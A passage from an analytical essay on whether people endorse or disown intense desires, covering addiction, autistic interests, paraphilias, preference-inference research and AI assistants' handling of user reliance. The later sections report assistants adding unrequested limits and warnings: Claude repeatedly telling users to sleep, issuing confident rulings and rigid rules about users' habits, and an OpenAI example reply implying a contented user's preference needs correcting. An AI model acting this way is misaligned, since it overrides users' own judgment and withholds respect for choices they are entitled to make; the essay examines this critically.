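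Pickard also rejects the idea that addicts have no choice. The 2016 paper cites laboratory studies in which addicted people often chose money over an immediate dose, and treatment programs in which small prizes for clean urine samples helped people stay off drugs. More recently, Pickard has looked for other reasons why people keep using drugs. *Craving for drugs* (2024) distinguishes cravings set off by reminders, cravings for something the drug helps a person achieve, and cravings that come from attachment to the drug.

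Pickard (2026), in *What Would You Do Alone in a Cage With Nothing but Cocaine*, adds that being an addict can become a valued identity. If drugs organize someone's day and supply most of their friends, quitting raises the question of who they would be afterwards. Pickard describes an informal study by the psychologist Robert West, who asked long-term smokers in the week they quit whether they saw themselves as smokers or ex-smokers. Six months later, half of the self-described ex-smokers were still not smoking, while all the self-described smokers had started again. Pickard takes this as a hint that identity affects behavior. The less dependent smokers may also have been more confident from the start, although Pickard reports that larger studies support a link between identity and abstinence.

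One of Kennett and colleagues' interviewees called herself a "willing addict" and said that being an addict was all she had ever wanted. The interviewers thought this had less to do with enjoying drugs than with her standing in a family of users and dealers, who admired her ability to get prescriptions. She sincerely wanted to be an addict, but she might have valued any role that earned the same respect. Ruth's game also gives her friends and an identity, as churches and football clubs do for other people. An identity is a reason for concern only when someone maintains it even though it severely harms them, which is what Pickard is trying to explain.

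### Autistic people's interests

Many autistic people have an intense interest in a particular subject. *Typical versus delayed speech onset influences verbal reporting of autistic interests* quotes DSM-5, which includes "fixated interests that are abnormal in intensity or focus" among the features of autism, and cites estimates that 70 to 90 percent of autistic adults who speak have such interests. An outsider could easily take one for an obsession, the clinical term for the intrusive thoughts in OCD. The outsider would sometimes be right that the person has OCD, since one estimate is that 22 percent of autistic adults have it at some point in their lives.

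Intensity alone doesn't establish whether a repetitive behavior comes from autism or OCD. *Repetitive Behaviors in Autism and Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder*, a systematic review, identified 11 studies that compared the overall intensity of autism-related repetitive behaviors and interests in autistic people and people with OCD. Ten found no significant difference.

People can often tell their own strong preferences from compulsions. Long, Cooper and Russell (2024), in *‘Autism is the Arena and OCD is the Lion’*, interviewed 15 autistic adults who had symptoms of OCD. The participants described their interests and repetitive behaviors as part of who they were. One said that stimming (repeated movements such as hand-flapping) "confirms who I am". Another said that autistic routines didn't take up time because they were how life went. The participants experienced OCD as an intruder, and tended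 to say that it came from their head or their brain rather than from themselves.

The boundary was not always clear. Participants said that a routine sometimes became part of their OCD and grew more intense and unpleasant, and that their obsessions could be related to their special interests. They also tried to suppress both kinds of behavior around other people, so hiding a behavior is poor evidence that the person disowns it. Long and colleagues warn that a therapist who doesn't tell the two kinds apart may try to reduce routines that help the patient. Their sample was small and excluded people with an intellectual disability, some of whom might not be able to explain the difference in an interview.

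Bayer and Dziobek (2026), in *Special Interests in Autism*, surveyed 60 autistic and 122 non-autistic adults about their most important interest. The autistic group relied on theirs more to manage emotions (by 0.64 standard deviations) and to learn (by 0.61). The largest difference, 1.39 standard deviations, was on a scale of negative experiences such as conflict, stigma and bad reactions from others. Some of the harm associated with these interests may therefore come from people who object to them.

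Henden worries about coping with drugs because it brings the bad feelings back in greater force. Using an interest to cope with stress need not have that effect. If an hour with railway maps leaves someone calmer for the rest of the day, it has helped in the way the person wanted.

### Monks and climbers

Watson compares two men who abstain from sex. One has decided that celibacy is the most fulfilling life for him. He sees something good in sex and accepts that he is giving it up. The other believes that his sexual desires are the work of the devil, so he doesn't think he is losing anything. Their outward behavior is the same, and Frankfurt's test would give the same answer for both, since each wants to resist his sexual desires. Watson's distinction between values and upbringing gives a reason to ask the second man more about his belief, though he may have examined it and still hold it.

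Catholic religious orders have long used a waiting period to test whether the desire to join is a person's own. Canon law requires at least a year as a novice and then at least three years under temporary vows before a monk or nun can make a permanent commitment. A passing enthusiasm would often fade in that time. The wait is worse at detecting pressure, because novices spend those years among people who keep confirming that they belong there.

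Someone who climbs without a rope may value the concentration or skill it demands, though observers often explain dangerous sports as thrill-seeking or a death wish. People who have never felt drawn to climbing will struggle to see this appeal. Watson similarly notes that people who have never craved tobacco are baffled that anyone would end a good meal by inhaling the fumes of a burning weed. Their bafflement shows that they lack the craving, but it is weak evidence of whether the smoker endorses it. Observers would learn more by finding out whether the climber knows how often such climbers die and turns back when the rock is wet.

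### Unusual sexual interests in DSM-5

DSM-5 defines a paraphilia as an intense and persistent sexual interest in something other than ordinary sexual activity with physically mature, consenting partners. A paraphilia is not in itself a disorder and does not necessarily call for treatment. It becomes a paraphilic disorder if it causes the person distress or impairment, or if satisfying it has harmed other people or put them at risk.

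A diagnosis of sexual masochism disorder requires at least six months of recurrent, intense arousal from being humiliated, beaten, bound or otherwise made to suffer, and this must cause significant distress or impairment. A woman who enjoys being tied up by her husband, and is untroubled by it, has an unusual interest but no disorder. However, someone who acts on an interest that involves people who have not consented, such as voyeurism, can be diagnosed without feeling any distress. Endorsing a desire may make it the person's own, but it doesn't give them the right to act on it without the consent of the others involved.

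The American Psychiatric Association explained in a fact sheet on DSM-5 that the distress must be about the interest itself and not merely result from society's disapproval. The manual's general definition of mental disorder also excludes conflicts between an individual and society, unless they result from a dysfunction in the individual. Suppose two men have the same fetish. One is anxious only because his colleagues might find out. The other would be unhappy even if nobody else cared, because he can't feel close to his wife without the fetish and wishes he could. The first man's anxiety wouldn't count toward a diagnosis, while the second man might have a disorder if his distress is serious enough.

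Clinicians can find this hard to judge, because people absorb the attitudes around them and then feel the resulting distress as their own. Shame can make people disown harmless desires, as many gay people did when psychiatrists still classed homosexuality as an illness. Impairment is similarly hard to judge. If an employer fires someone after learning about their private life, that person lost the job because of the employer's reaction, not because the desire stopped them from working.

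ICD-11 also excludes distress that simply results from rejection or the fear of it. However, it allows a diagnosis for solitary or consensual sexual behavior that carries a significant risk of injury or death, although neither manual has an equivalent diagnosis for climbing without a rope.

### Rare desires and stereotypes

Most people know plenty of football fans, so they know that someone can care enormously about football and still hold down a job. They have much less to go on when a desire is rare. If one adult in ten has an interest, a person with 300 acquaintances will know about 30 people who have it. If one in a thousand has it, there is roughly a three in four chance that the same person knows nobody who does. If people also keep the interest private, that person may never knowingly meet anyone who has it.

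People who don't know anyone with an unusual desire get their idea of such people from news reports, films and court cases, which show people in trouble more often than contented ones. Pickard writes that once we place a person in a social group, we expect them to have the beliefs, desires and behavior we associate with the group, and that these expectations often contain stereotypes. A man who spends every Saturday at a fetish club seems driven, though he would seem loyal if he spent them at football matches. The rarer the preference, the less evidence observers have to correct that impression. Clinicians know more about unusual desires than most people, but they mainly meet people who have come for help.

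*Autistic interests*, a 2026 paper, lists standard examples from writing about autism, including train schedules, ceiling fans and a 12-year-old who talked nonstop about airplane windows. In Bayer and Dziobek's survey, the most common interests among autistic adults were the creative arts (57 percent) and history and education (40 percent). The groups differed, since the standard examples came largely from people with an intellectual disability or high support needs. But a clinician who learned about autism from those examples might not recognize a passion for the violin as an autistic interest, or might assume that a passion for ceiling fans must be a symptom.

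Familiarity can cause the opposite mistake, making a serious problem look ordinary. One of Kennett and colleagues' interviewees had a boss who also drank heavily. By the time the boss suggested going for a beer at lunchtime, the interviewee would already have had six.

### What a person's own word can settle

People are usually the best source on what their desire feels like, what they see in it and what they would miss without it. The autistic adults in Long and colleagues' study could describe a difference that measures of intensity had not detected. An observer who wants to overrule their testimony should be able to point to a specific fault in it, rather than to the strangeness of the desire. Such faults include a mistake about the activity's downsides, pressure from other people, and an answer that changes whenever the desire is present.

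A person's word is weaker evidence about causes and the future. Ruth can truthfully say that she loves the game without knowing whether it is affecting her health. Owen can sincerely say at breakfast that he won't play that night and still be wrong. People who say they can't stop, or that they could stop whenever they liked, are making predictions they may never have tested.

Asking again at a different time, away from the activity, would resolve some of these cases. It would show that Ruth's view is steady and that Owen's depends on when he is asked. It might not help with the interviewee who loved using drugs and hated what came with it. That person was already being honest, and more questions might never settle which desire was really theirs.

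## Can software tell from behavior which desires a person disowns?

A friend can ask Ruth and Owen about the game on a quiet Sunday morning, but most software never asks and has to infer how they feel about it from what they did.

Suppose that, on reflection, Ruth and Owen both value stopping for the night at 6, while Ruth values playing at 8 and Owen values it at 3. When Owen decides, however, he feels a pull that adds 5 to the weight he gives playing. The table also includes Nadia, an invented player who dislikes the game and feels an even stronger pull.

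| Player | Value of playing | Added pull | Weight in the decision | Value of stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 8 | 0 | 8 | 6 |
| Owen | 3 | 5 | 8 | 6 |
| Nadia | −2 | 10 | 8 | 6 |

Ruth, Owen and Nadia all play, and software could not tell them apart by observing more evenings. If their choices were slightly random, and more predictable when the gap between playing and stopping was larger, software could infer from thousands of nights that the gap is 2 for each of them. If the game company charged for each evening, all three would quit at the same price. Neither kind of evidence shows how much of the 8 is value and how much is pull, which an assistant needs to know. Talking the players out of an evening's play would leave Ruth worse off by 2, Owen better off by 3 and Nadia better off by 8.

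### Why the simplest explanation does not settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a general version of this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person with three mathematical objects. A policy, π, specifies what the person does in every situation. A reward function, R, scores each action in each situation between −1 and 1, according to how much the person wants it. A planner, p, is any rule that turns a reward function into a policy, so it contains all the person's skill, bias and weakness of will. A planner and a reward function explain the person's behavior if p(R) = π. The software starts with π and has to infer p and R.

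Their first theorem is that any reward function can explain any policy. The proof pairs the reward function with a planner that ignores it and always produces the policy in question. Owen's evenings are therefore consistent with loving the game, hating it or caring only about stamps. The proof assumes that the software knows the whole policy, so even a program that predicted Owen perfectly would be no closer to an answer.

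When several explanations fit the same data, scientists usually favor the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward function. Any pair that explains Owen's behavior contains enough information to reproduce his policy, because applying the planner to the reward function gives π. No such pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself. But three absurd pairs take only a few more instructions than the policy:

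- Owen wants nothing at all, and his planner produces his usual behavior regardless.
- Owen is perfectly rational and wants whatever he is doing at each moment, including making the resolution at breakfast and breaking it at night.
- Owen hates everything he does and always picks the action he hates most.

A realistic account of Owen is probably longer because it has to specify how strong the pull is, when it acts and what he would choose without it. His policy doesn't determine those facts. Even if software found the realistic account, reversing both the desires and the planner would produce another account, in which Owen reliably pursues the opposite of what he wants. The reversed account would predict the same behavior and be about equally simple.

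Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that a "reasonable" account is longer, because they could not define "reasonable" formally. Their result also depends on the programming language, since someone could design one that expresses that account as a single symbol. They found that counting a program's running time as well as its length would not fix the simplicity rule.

The perfectly rational Owen is the user that a service assumes when it gives people more of whatever they chose last time.

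To break the tie, software needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, about what people are likely to want or what counts as reasoning well. Observation alone can't supply them. People need them too, and we must share many of them, since we often agree about what others want and when they are being irrational. One might be that people want what they choose, apart from random slips. Another might be that plans made in advance show a person's real preference, and a third that calm, sincere statements do.

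Seeing how a person reaches a decision can also help. In one of their examples, Alice calls a bet at poker. She may want to win money or to flatter Bob by letting him win. If we could see that she was calculating the odds from her cards, and not judging Bob's hand by his confidence, we could conclude that she wanted the money. But this works only if we know what the steps in her thinking mean, which is much harder to learn for a brain than for a labeled computer program.

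### When near rewards weigh more

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) built one such assumption into software in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*. They assumed that people may discount the future hyperbolically, so a reward's weight falls steeply over the first short delay and more slowly after that. In the simplest version, a reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + d) of its full value.

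This can produce Owen's change of mind. Suppose a midnight match is worth 4 to him and a rested morning is worth 6, with time counted in eight-hour blocks. At eight in the morning, the match is two blocks away and counts as 1.33, while the next morning is three blocks away and counts as 1.5, so Owen resolves to sleep. At midnight, the match counts as 4 and the rested morning as only 3, so he plays. Evans and colleagues treat the full values, 4 and 6, as his preferences and the steep discounting as a bias. With that assumption, software can conclude that someone prefers an option they seldom choose.

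The main example is a person looking for somewhere to eat. Alice sets out for a vegetarian cafe, passes a donut shop on the way and goes in. She is naive, meaning she didn't foresee the temptation. Beth has similar tastes but is sophisticated, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop. Given the route, the software calculates the probability of each of many combinations of tastes, beliefs, discounting and random error.

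In one test, a person chose the donut shop twice and the cafe once. The software gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the cafe. A version that did not allow for inconsistent discounting gave the opposite result, a preference for donuts. Evans and colleagues showed the same three trips to 50 people, and 54 percent thought the person preferred the cafe. The margin of error was 7 percentage points, so the group may have been evenly split.

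In another experiment, the judges' explanations depended heavily on what they had already seen the person do. People who had seen the person favor the cafe on two trips rated temptation as the best explanation for the person ending up at the donut shop. People without that history more often suggested a simple preference or a false belief. They might, for example, think the person didn't know about a closer donut shop. The judges therefore inferred temptation mainly when they had an independent reason to think the person wanted something else.

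Software without such a reason could easily misread Ruth. Suppose she sets out for the gym but turns back when a teammate messages that the league is a player short. The model has terms for temptation, false beliefs and random error, but none for a good new reason or a wish for variety, so it might treat her turning back as evidence that she disowns her desire to play. It could also miss Owen, because he makes his resolutions silently and never starts a walk that the software could see him abandon.

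People who know their own weaknesses leave even less evidence. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the example of a gym membership that costs 1. Exercising then costs 16 and later brings a benefit worth 30. With hyperbolic discounting, the plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1 in advance, so a naive person buys the membership. Once they have paid, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so they go home. A sophisticated person foresees this and doesn't buy the membership. An observer could easily conclude that this person has no interest in getting fit.

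Skalse and Abate also proved that in nearly every environment they consider, any reward function has an alternative that produces the same behavior but implies a different best choice for a person who discounts consistently. In those environments, software can't tell from behavior alone which function is right, even if it knows exactly how the person discounts and has unlimited data. For example, Owen's match is worth 4 and his rested morning 6. Ruth doesn't start work until noon, so we could give her match a value of 1 and her early morning a value of 0. At midnight, when the morning counts for half its value, playing comes out ahead by 1 for both Owen (4 − 3) and Ruth (1 − 0). If the morning counted in full, Owen should go to bed and Ruth should play.

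The theorem shows that a rival explanation exists, but not that it is plausible. It also concerns behavior in a single environment. In a different one, where both players had to decide at breakfast whether to play that night, Owen would choose sleep and Ruth would choose the game.

### A player with two systems

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, modeled a platform that wants to make its users happy but sees only how long they stay. Each user has an impulsive "system 1" and a reflective "system 2". If the current item appeals to system 1, the user goes on to the next. Otherwise, system 2 decides whether to stay.

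Three numbers describe the content. The value of an item to system 2 is v, and the chance that system 2 still wants more after each item is q. The chance that an item hooks system 1 is p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreishness", as with potato chips. If the time an item takes would be worth 1 elsewhere, the averages for a user who visits are:

- Session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)
- Net benefit = (v − 1)/(1 − q) − p/(1 − p)

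The first term in each formula covers the items that system 2 wants. The second covers the later items, which the user consumes only because system 1 is hooked. These later items lengthen the session but bring no benefit.

Suppose Ruth and Owen's matches last half an hour and are worth 6 to each player for as long as system 2 wants them.

| | Ruth | Owen |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that system 2 still wants more (q) | 8/9 | 1/2 |
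| Chance that system 1 is hooked (p) | 1/2 | 8/9 |
| Average number of matches that system 2 wants | 9 | 2 |
| Average number of further matches | 1 | 8 |
| Average session | 10 matches (5 hours) | 10 matches (5 hours) |
| Net benefit | 44 | 2 |

Swapping p and q leaves the distribution of session lengths unchanged, so a company could not tell the two players apart even with a complete record of those lengths. A company that tried to help by lengthening sessions might also drive Owen away. If a new feature raised his further matches from 8 to 11, his net benefit would fall to −1 and he would stop visiting. The company would see his sessions get longer and longer and then stop, which Kleinberg and colleagues compare to going "cold turkey".

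They suggest collecting other evidence. A platform could ask users how long they had wanted to stay and compare their answers with how long they stayed. It could insert breaks, which give system 2 a chance to end the session, or track which users add breaks themselves. It could also check whether fewer people visit as sessions get longer. The paper is theoretical and doesn't test any of this on real users.

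The two-system model treats system 2's preferences as the person's real ones. That fits Owen, but it could be wrong for someone who starts each match automatically and is glad afterward. Once system 2 has finished, the model counts any further time under system 1's control as a pure loss. A program that took every unreflective click as a sign of system 1 could classify Ruth with Owen if she never stopped to think between matches, even if she was content.

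The model also leaves out part of Owen's problem, which is that he resolves not to play at all and then opens the game anyway. This can't happen in the model, because System 2 decides whether to open the game and correctly predicts how the session will go on average. Software based on the model would therefore treat each visit as a sign that he expected to benefit.

### Whether there is a true preference to find

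Both models assume that a person has consistent preferences underneath their mistakes. Economists call the attempt to recover these preferences "preference purification". Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) object in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* that this approach treats a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychology. If there is no such inner agent, removing someone's errors may leave no definite preference.

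Someone who takes whichever dessert is at the front of a cafeteria counter may have no hidden ranking of cake and fruit. Similarly, the player who has never considered whether they want to want the game may have no hidden preference about it. If so, any "true" preference that software reported would be invented. Owen is an easier case because he has a view of his evenings, which he can hold without being perfectly rational.

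Behavioral welfare economics can reply with an approach that the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel had already developed, which works from choices and doesn't assume an inner agent. Roughly, one option is better for a person than another if the person never picks the other when both are available. Bernheim and Rangel use the term "ancillary conditions" for circumstances, such as the time of day, that may affect a choice without changing the options. Ruth chooses the game at breakfast and at midnight, so playing is better for her. Owen chooses sleep at breakfast and the game at midnight, so his choices don't rank the two. An analyst can rank them only by discarding one of his choices, and Bernheim and Rangel want independent evidence that something went wrong with that choice, such as a misunderstanding of the options.

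This protects Ruth well, because no amount of enthusiasm counts against her. It helps Owen only if someone can justify ignoring what he chooses at midnight. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that a theory built on preferences can't determine which conditions are ancillary, so economists need outside judgments about what is good for people. Armstrong and Mindermann reached much the same conclusion about software. Discarding Owen's midnight choices because he is addicted would also be circular if those choices were the evidence of his addiction.

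*The Econ within or the Econ above* tries another way to save purification, using structural rationality, which philosophers usually take to mean that a person's attitudes fit together. Owen's intention to sleep doesn't fit with what he does at night, and we can recognize this without imagining a second Owen inside him. But he could restore consistency by giving up either the game or the resolution, and consistency alone doesn't favor one over the other.

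*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* finds that economists differ mainly in the principle they use to infer welfare from behavior. Some assume that what is good for a person stays the same across contexts, while others rely on consumer sovereignty, which gives authority to the person's own choices. An assistant following the first principle would have to overrule either Owen's choice at breakfast or his choice at midnight. If it followed the second by deferring to every choice, it would help him make a plan in the morning and break it that night.

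### Reading motives from screens and conversations

Language models can use much more than a log of session times. *Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that takes screenshots as a person uses a computer and turns them into written observations. A language model groups each day's observations and proposes motives that might explain them, and the system repeats this step across several days to find broader patterns. One participant's results included the claim that their use of productivity tools showed an intention to work but didn't always lead to work.

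Nine participants recorded at least four days of activity and rated statements about themselves from −3 to 3. They gave the inferred motives an average of 1.17 for revealing something important about who they were, compared with −0.37 for statements from an earlier system that mainly described behavior. The motives scored slightly lower on accuracy (1.30 compared with 1.72), but the difference was not statistically significant. In a separate test, 12 people rated actions proposed by an assistant that used the inferred motives. They thought these actions addressed their underlying needs better (4.60 out of 7, compared with 3.84) and were just as useful right away.

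These results from small groups are encouraging, but the participants judged whether the statements felt true to them. People often accept broad descriptions of their character as accurate, and an explanation can feel insightful without being correct. The study also didn't test whether the system could separate desires people endorse from desires they disown.

One of the system's errors was close to a false alarm. It detected that a participant spent time cooking with friends and presented this as a harmful conflict with his research. He started to wonder, "do I have a problem?" He agreed that cooking and research competed for his time, but not that this was bad for him. The system could infer from his activity that he had less time for research, but not whether he minded.

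The system's design may make such errors more likely. Zhao and colleagues instructed the language model to group observations that were in tension, contradictory or part of a recurring pattern. Nearly everyone with a passion gives up something for it, so a program told to look for tension will usually find some. Another participant said that the results reflected who she was during spring break, when the system was collecting observations. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their system overinterprets behavior and could become paternalistic, and they recommend involving users in drawing conclusions.

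Edelman and colleagues would instead give AI systems a more structured account of what people value, so that the systems could distinguish values from tastes, passing fads and addictions. They want the systems to identify what "most people would recognize as legitimate values", such as love, responsibility and community. This could help an assistant distinguish endless scrolling from the connection a user was hoping for. But it could also lead the assistant to discount rare interests, such as a devotion to ceiling fans, which most people would not recognize as a value. Edelman and colleagues describe the approach as still mostly theoretical.

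What people say can greatly reduce the ambiguity. If Owen tells an assistant at breakfast that he wishes he could stop playing at night, that sentence distinguishes him from Ruth better than a year of logs. The impossibility result still applies, because speaking is also behavior, and some planner could produce the same sentence from any reward function. The software therefore still has to assume that Owen means what he says. That assumption is easier to defend than one about discounting, because whether he disowns the desire depends on his own judgment, and he is reporting that judgment.

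Many conversations contain no such sentence. At a quarter to one, Ruth and Owen may both type the same request for a good opening move. Ruth might also joke that she is hopelessly addicted, and a program that interpreted the joke literally would be less accurate than one that had no access to her messages. Language models learn from human writing, so they probably pick up many of the shared assumptions people rely on to understand each other. They may also pick up the stereotypes that make a rare desire look like a symptom.

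An assistant could ask directly, but the question may affect the answer. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review evidence that people often form preferences while answering questions about them, and conclude that asking is an intervention. Anderson and Wood's experiment with Instagram users provides similar evidence. If an assistant asked Ruth every night whether she really wanted to play, she might begin to doubt it, and the assistant could mistake the doubt it had caused for a desire to stop.

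## What mistakes do present AI assistants make in each direction?

People like Ruth and Owen already use AI assistants, so the companies behind these products have to act before there is a reliable way to tell the two apart. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have each published guidance on how an assistant should treat someone who may be relying on it too much. Much of this guidance concerns attachment to the assistant rather than to games or running, but it involves the same problem of telling such people apart.

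### Where the companies draw the line

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a guide, or "taxonomy", for training and testing ChatGPT on conversations about emotional reliance. It separates "healthy engagement" from concerning use, such as an exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of the person's relationships, well-being or obligations. This distinction is sensible on paper, because being very fond of a chatbot would not be enough to count as concerning use, and damage to relationships and obligations is what the questionnaire researchers call conflict, a core criterion.

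OpenAI's example is harder to reconcile with that line. A user tells ChatGPT that they like talking to AIs more than to real people. In the recommended reply, ChatGPT thanks the user and explains that it is there "to add to the good things people give you, not replace them". It adds that real people can surprise and challenge the user, and that the user deserves connection with others too. Then it asks what makes these conversations feel easier or better than talking to people.

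This reply may be trying to correct a preference the user endorses. The user has not mentioned losing friends, being unhappy or wishing things were different. Someone with a busy social life might still prefer a chatbot for a two-hour argument about Byzantine coins, and then there would be nothing to correct. The closing question is the useful part because the answer might show whether there is a problem, but the assistant asks it after already implying that there is one.

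ChatGPT doesn't refuse to talk or hint at illness in this reply, and a contented user loses only a few seconds reading it. Earlier messages may also have given better grounds for concern, since the user's sentence begins with "That's why". But OpenAI chose this exchange to illustrate emotional reliance, and the part it printed shows only a preference.

The Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, has a similar principle. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an October 2025 update added a section called "Respect real-world ties", which discourages language that could contribute to isolation or to emotional reliance on the assistant. The section has "root" authority, which nobody can override in a conversation. An August 2026 update clarified the principles on how assistants should relate to teenagers.

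Users can change many of the other rules. In one example from OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a user asks to be roasted, and the assistant should do it because users can waive the rule against abuse. Users can't waive the rule that leads the assistant to recommend human company. But how often that rule requires such recommendations is open to interpretation, so the assistant may or may not stop making them when a contented user asks.

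Elsewhere OpenAI is wary of imposing its own idea of a good life. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives the example of a user who wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The assistant should write the plan, and it breaks the rules if it starts with ethical questions. The company also promises to optimize responses for the user's benefit and not for "non-beneficial time-on-site", but it can keep that promise only as well as it can tell beneficial time from non-beneficial time.

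Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) comes closer to Frankfurt's test. Anthropic writes that "acceptable forms of reliance are those that a person would endorse on reflection", and gives the example of someone who asks for a piece of code and doesn't want to learn how to write it. It makes an exception for people who have said they want to improve their own skills. The exception fits Owen, who says at breakfast that he wants to stop playing at night.

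A second exception is less faithful to the test. It covers cases where Claude "can reasonably infer" that dependence isn't in the person's interest. But people can endorse things that aren't in their interest. A smoker may know the risks and be happy to go on smoking. Anthropic tries to limit the harm by noting that people see paternalism and moralizing as disrespectful, and by telling Claude not to assume too much about what a user "really" wants and to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. It also warns that being unhelpful is never automatically safe.

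These documents describe the companies' aims. OpenAI says that its production models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec, and Claude was sometimes paternalistic in the months after Anthropic published the constitution.

### Bedtime at half past eight in the morning

*Claude is telling users to go to sleep mid-session* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, May 2026) reported that hundreds of people on Reddit had described Claude telling them to get some rest. The reports went back months. Claude told one user to go to sleep "for the THIRD time tonight". Another user said Claude often did this at around 8:30 in the morning, suggesting they pick things up again in the morning. Some people found the reminders thoughtful and others annoying.

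Anthropic employee Sam McAllister confirmed on X that the company knew about the behavior, called it a "character tic," and hoped to fix it in future models. So the reminders were real, but the article gives no figure for how often they appeared, and people who post on Reddit about a chatbot's habits are not a random sample of its users.

The cause is also unclear. When an assistant tells someone to go to bed in the morning, it is clearly not responding to a late hour. Outside experts suggested to Quiroz-Gutierrez that Claude might be repeating phrases from its training data, following hidden instructions, or wrapping up because the conversation was nearing the limit of how much text the model can handle at once. If any of these is right, the reminders did not come from a judgment about the user.

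Some reminders must have reached people like Owen at a quarter to one, and a few of those people may have been grateful. But that would be luck, because Ruth and a nurse who had just started a shift would have got the same message. For those two, the reminder is a false alarm, though a mild one because it doesn't suggest that they are ill. It still implies that staying up is a lapse that needs correcting, and it becomes a nuisance by the third time.

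In *The Long Conversation Problem*, Fitzgerald raises a more serious complaint about instructions that appeared during long chats with Claude, objecting that users could read them mid-conversation in the display of Claude's reasoning. As Fitzgerald quotes them, the instructions told Claude not to open with praise, to evaluate users' theories critically, and not to reinforce the beliefs of anyone who seemed to be unknowingly showing signs of mania, psychosis or a similar condition.

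Fitzgerald describes this as an order to start scanning users for symptoms and to treat long engagement as inherently suspicious. The quoted wording is milder, since it covers what Claude should do if it notices signs and includes no instruction to look for them or diagnose anyone. But someone who sees those words appear after three hours on a theory could easily take them personally. Fitzgerald reports that the instructions appeared whatever the subject, and quotes a user whose long conversations had all recently turned into arguments about the instructions.

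The article is an opinion piece by someone who disliked the feature. Its claims that the instructions traumatized users are not based on any survey or clinical assessment, and its main example is an unnamed user. The article helps show how being watched for symptoms can feel, but it is weak evidence of how many people felt that way or how often Claude wrongly treated someone as unwell.

There is a better reason to use the length of a chat as a trigger than to count the hours spent on other activities, because a chatbot takes part in the activity it is monitoring. An assistant that has agreed with a user 50 times may have helped to build a false belief, so a long chat is a fair reason for it to check its own earlier answers. It is a much weaker reason to think differently about the user. OpenAI has also added reminders to take breaks during long sessions, and these don't mention psychosis.

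Fitzgerald wants such mechanisms hidden. Hiding them would spare people the insult, but users couldn't object to an instruction they can't see. It would also conflict with the article's call for explicit consent and a way to opt out, which would require the company to tell users about the instruction.

### Asking Claude for a ruling

Complaints and company examples can't show what usually happens in private conversations. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from December 12 to 19, 2025. They looked for what they call disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation would lead a person to form false beliefs, make value judgments that aren't really theirs, or act against their values. They mostly measured the risk rather than the outcome, because a transcript seldom shows what the person values.

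A small language model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated the rest for each risk as none, mild, moderate or severe. To protect privacy, the researchers used software to group similar conversations and summarize each group. The larger model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95 percent of the time. That is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, since a "moderate" rating would count as agreement if the human had said "mild" or "severe".

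One of the groups covers many of the proposed behavioral addictions. Its users asked Claude about their spending, gaming, social media, substance use and dating, as well as their careers. In conversations of roughly ten to more than 200 exchanges, Claude told them what they "should" and "must" do and prescribed rigid rules, without steering them back to what they thought mattered. Users accepted its descriptions of their habits as "pathological or virtuous" with replies such as "you're right", and frequently adopted its standards as their own.

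Rulings like these could be wrong in either direction. Suppose Ruth asked whether 35 hours a week was too much, and Claude told her she had a problem. If she replied "you're right", the transcript would look like a success. If Owen asked the same question on a bad night and Claude told him everyone needs a hobby, he would probably thank it too. The summary can't show how many rulings were mistaken, because the researchers had no way to find out what the users would have thought on reflection. They rated the group's risk as moderate and gave no separate figure for its size.

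In conversations with a moderate or severe risk to value judgments, users almost always asked for a verdict, with questions like "is this okay" and "am I doing the right thing", and few pushed back against the one they got. This complicates the criticism, because a person who wants a blunt opinion about their spending may be annoyed by an assistant that keeps asking what money means to them, and withholding the opinion for their own good would be paternalistic. Sharma and colleagues accept that deferring to someone isn't a problem in itself.

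Claude's rulings are worrying because they sounded so certain when it had heard only one side of the story. The Instagram experiment, in which a short reading made people feel more addicted, is another reason for care. A verdict that a user requests from an assistant they trust might have a stronger effect, although Sharma and colleagues' data can't show whether it does.

The rates vary a great deal by subject. In the table, the figures for particular subjects are shares of the conversations about that subject.

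| What the classifiers found | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe risk of false beliefs | 0.076% |
| Moderate or severe risk of any kind: relationships and lifestyle | about 8% |
| Moderate or severe risk of any kind: society and culture | about 5% |
| Moderate or severe risk of any kind: health and wellness | about 5% |
| Moderate or severe risk of any kind: software development | under 1% |
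| Signs that a user had adopted a false belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |

Severe cases are rare, but about one in twelve lifestyle conversations carried at least a moderate risk. The last two figures are probably too low, because they depend on users returning to the same chat and saying what had happened. The researchers found no confirmed case in this sample of a user adopting a value judgment that wasn't theirs, but a user who had wrongly accepted that their hobby was an illness would have had no reason to complain. All the figures come from one week of conversations with one company's assistant.

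The classifiers also produced false positives. One was meant to detect users who treat the AI as an authority over them, for example by calling it "Master". But the 539 conversations in these groups included many in which the user was in charge and had told Claude to call them by such a title. In 15 to 20 cases, the evidence included phrases such as "Problem solved, my master" in computer code or in the AI's own replies.

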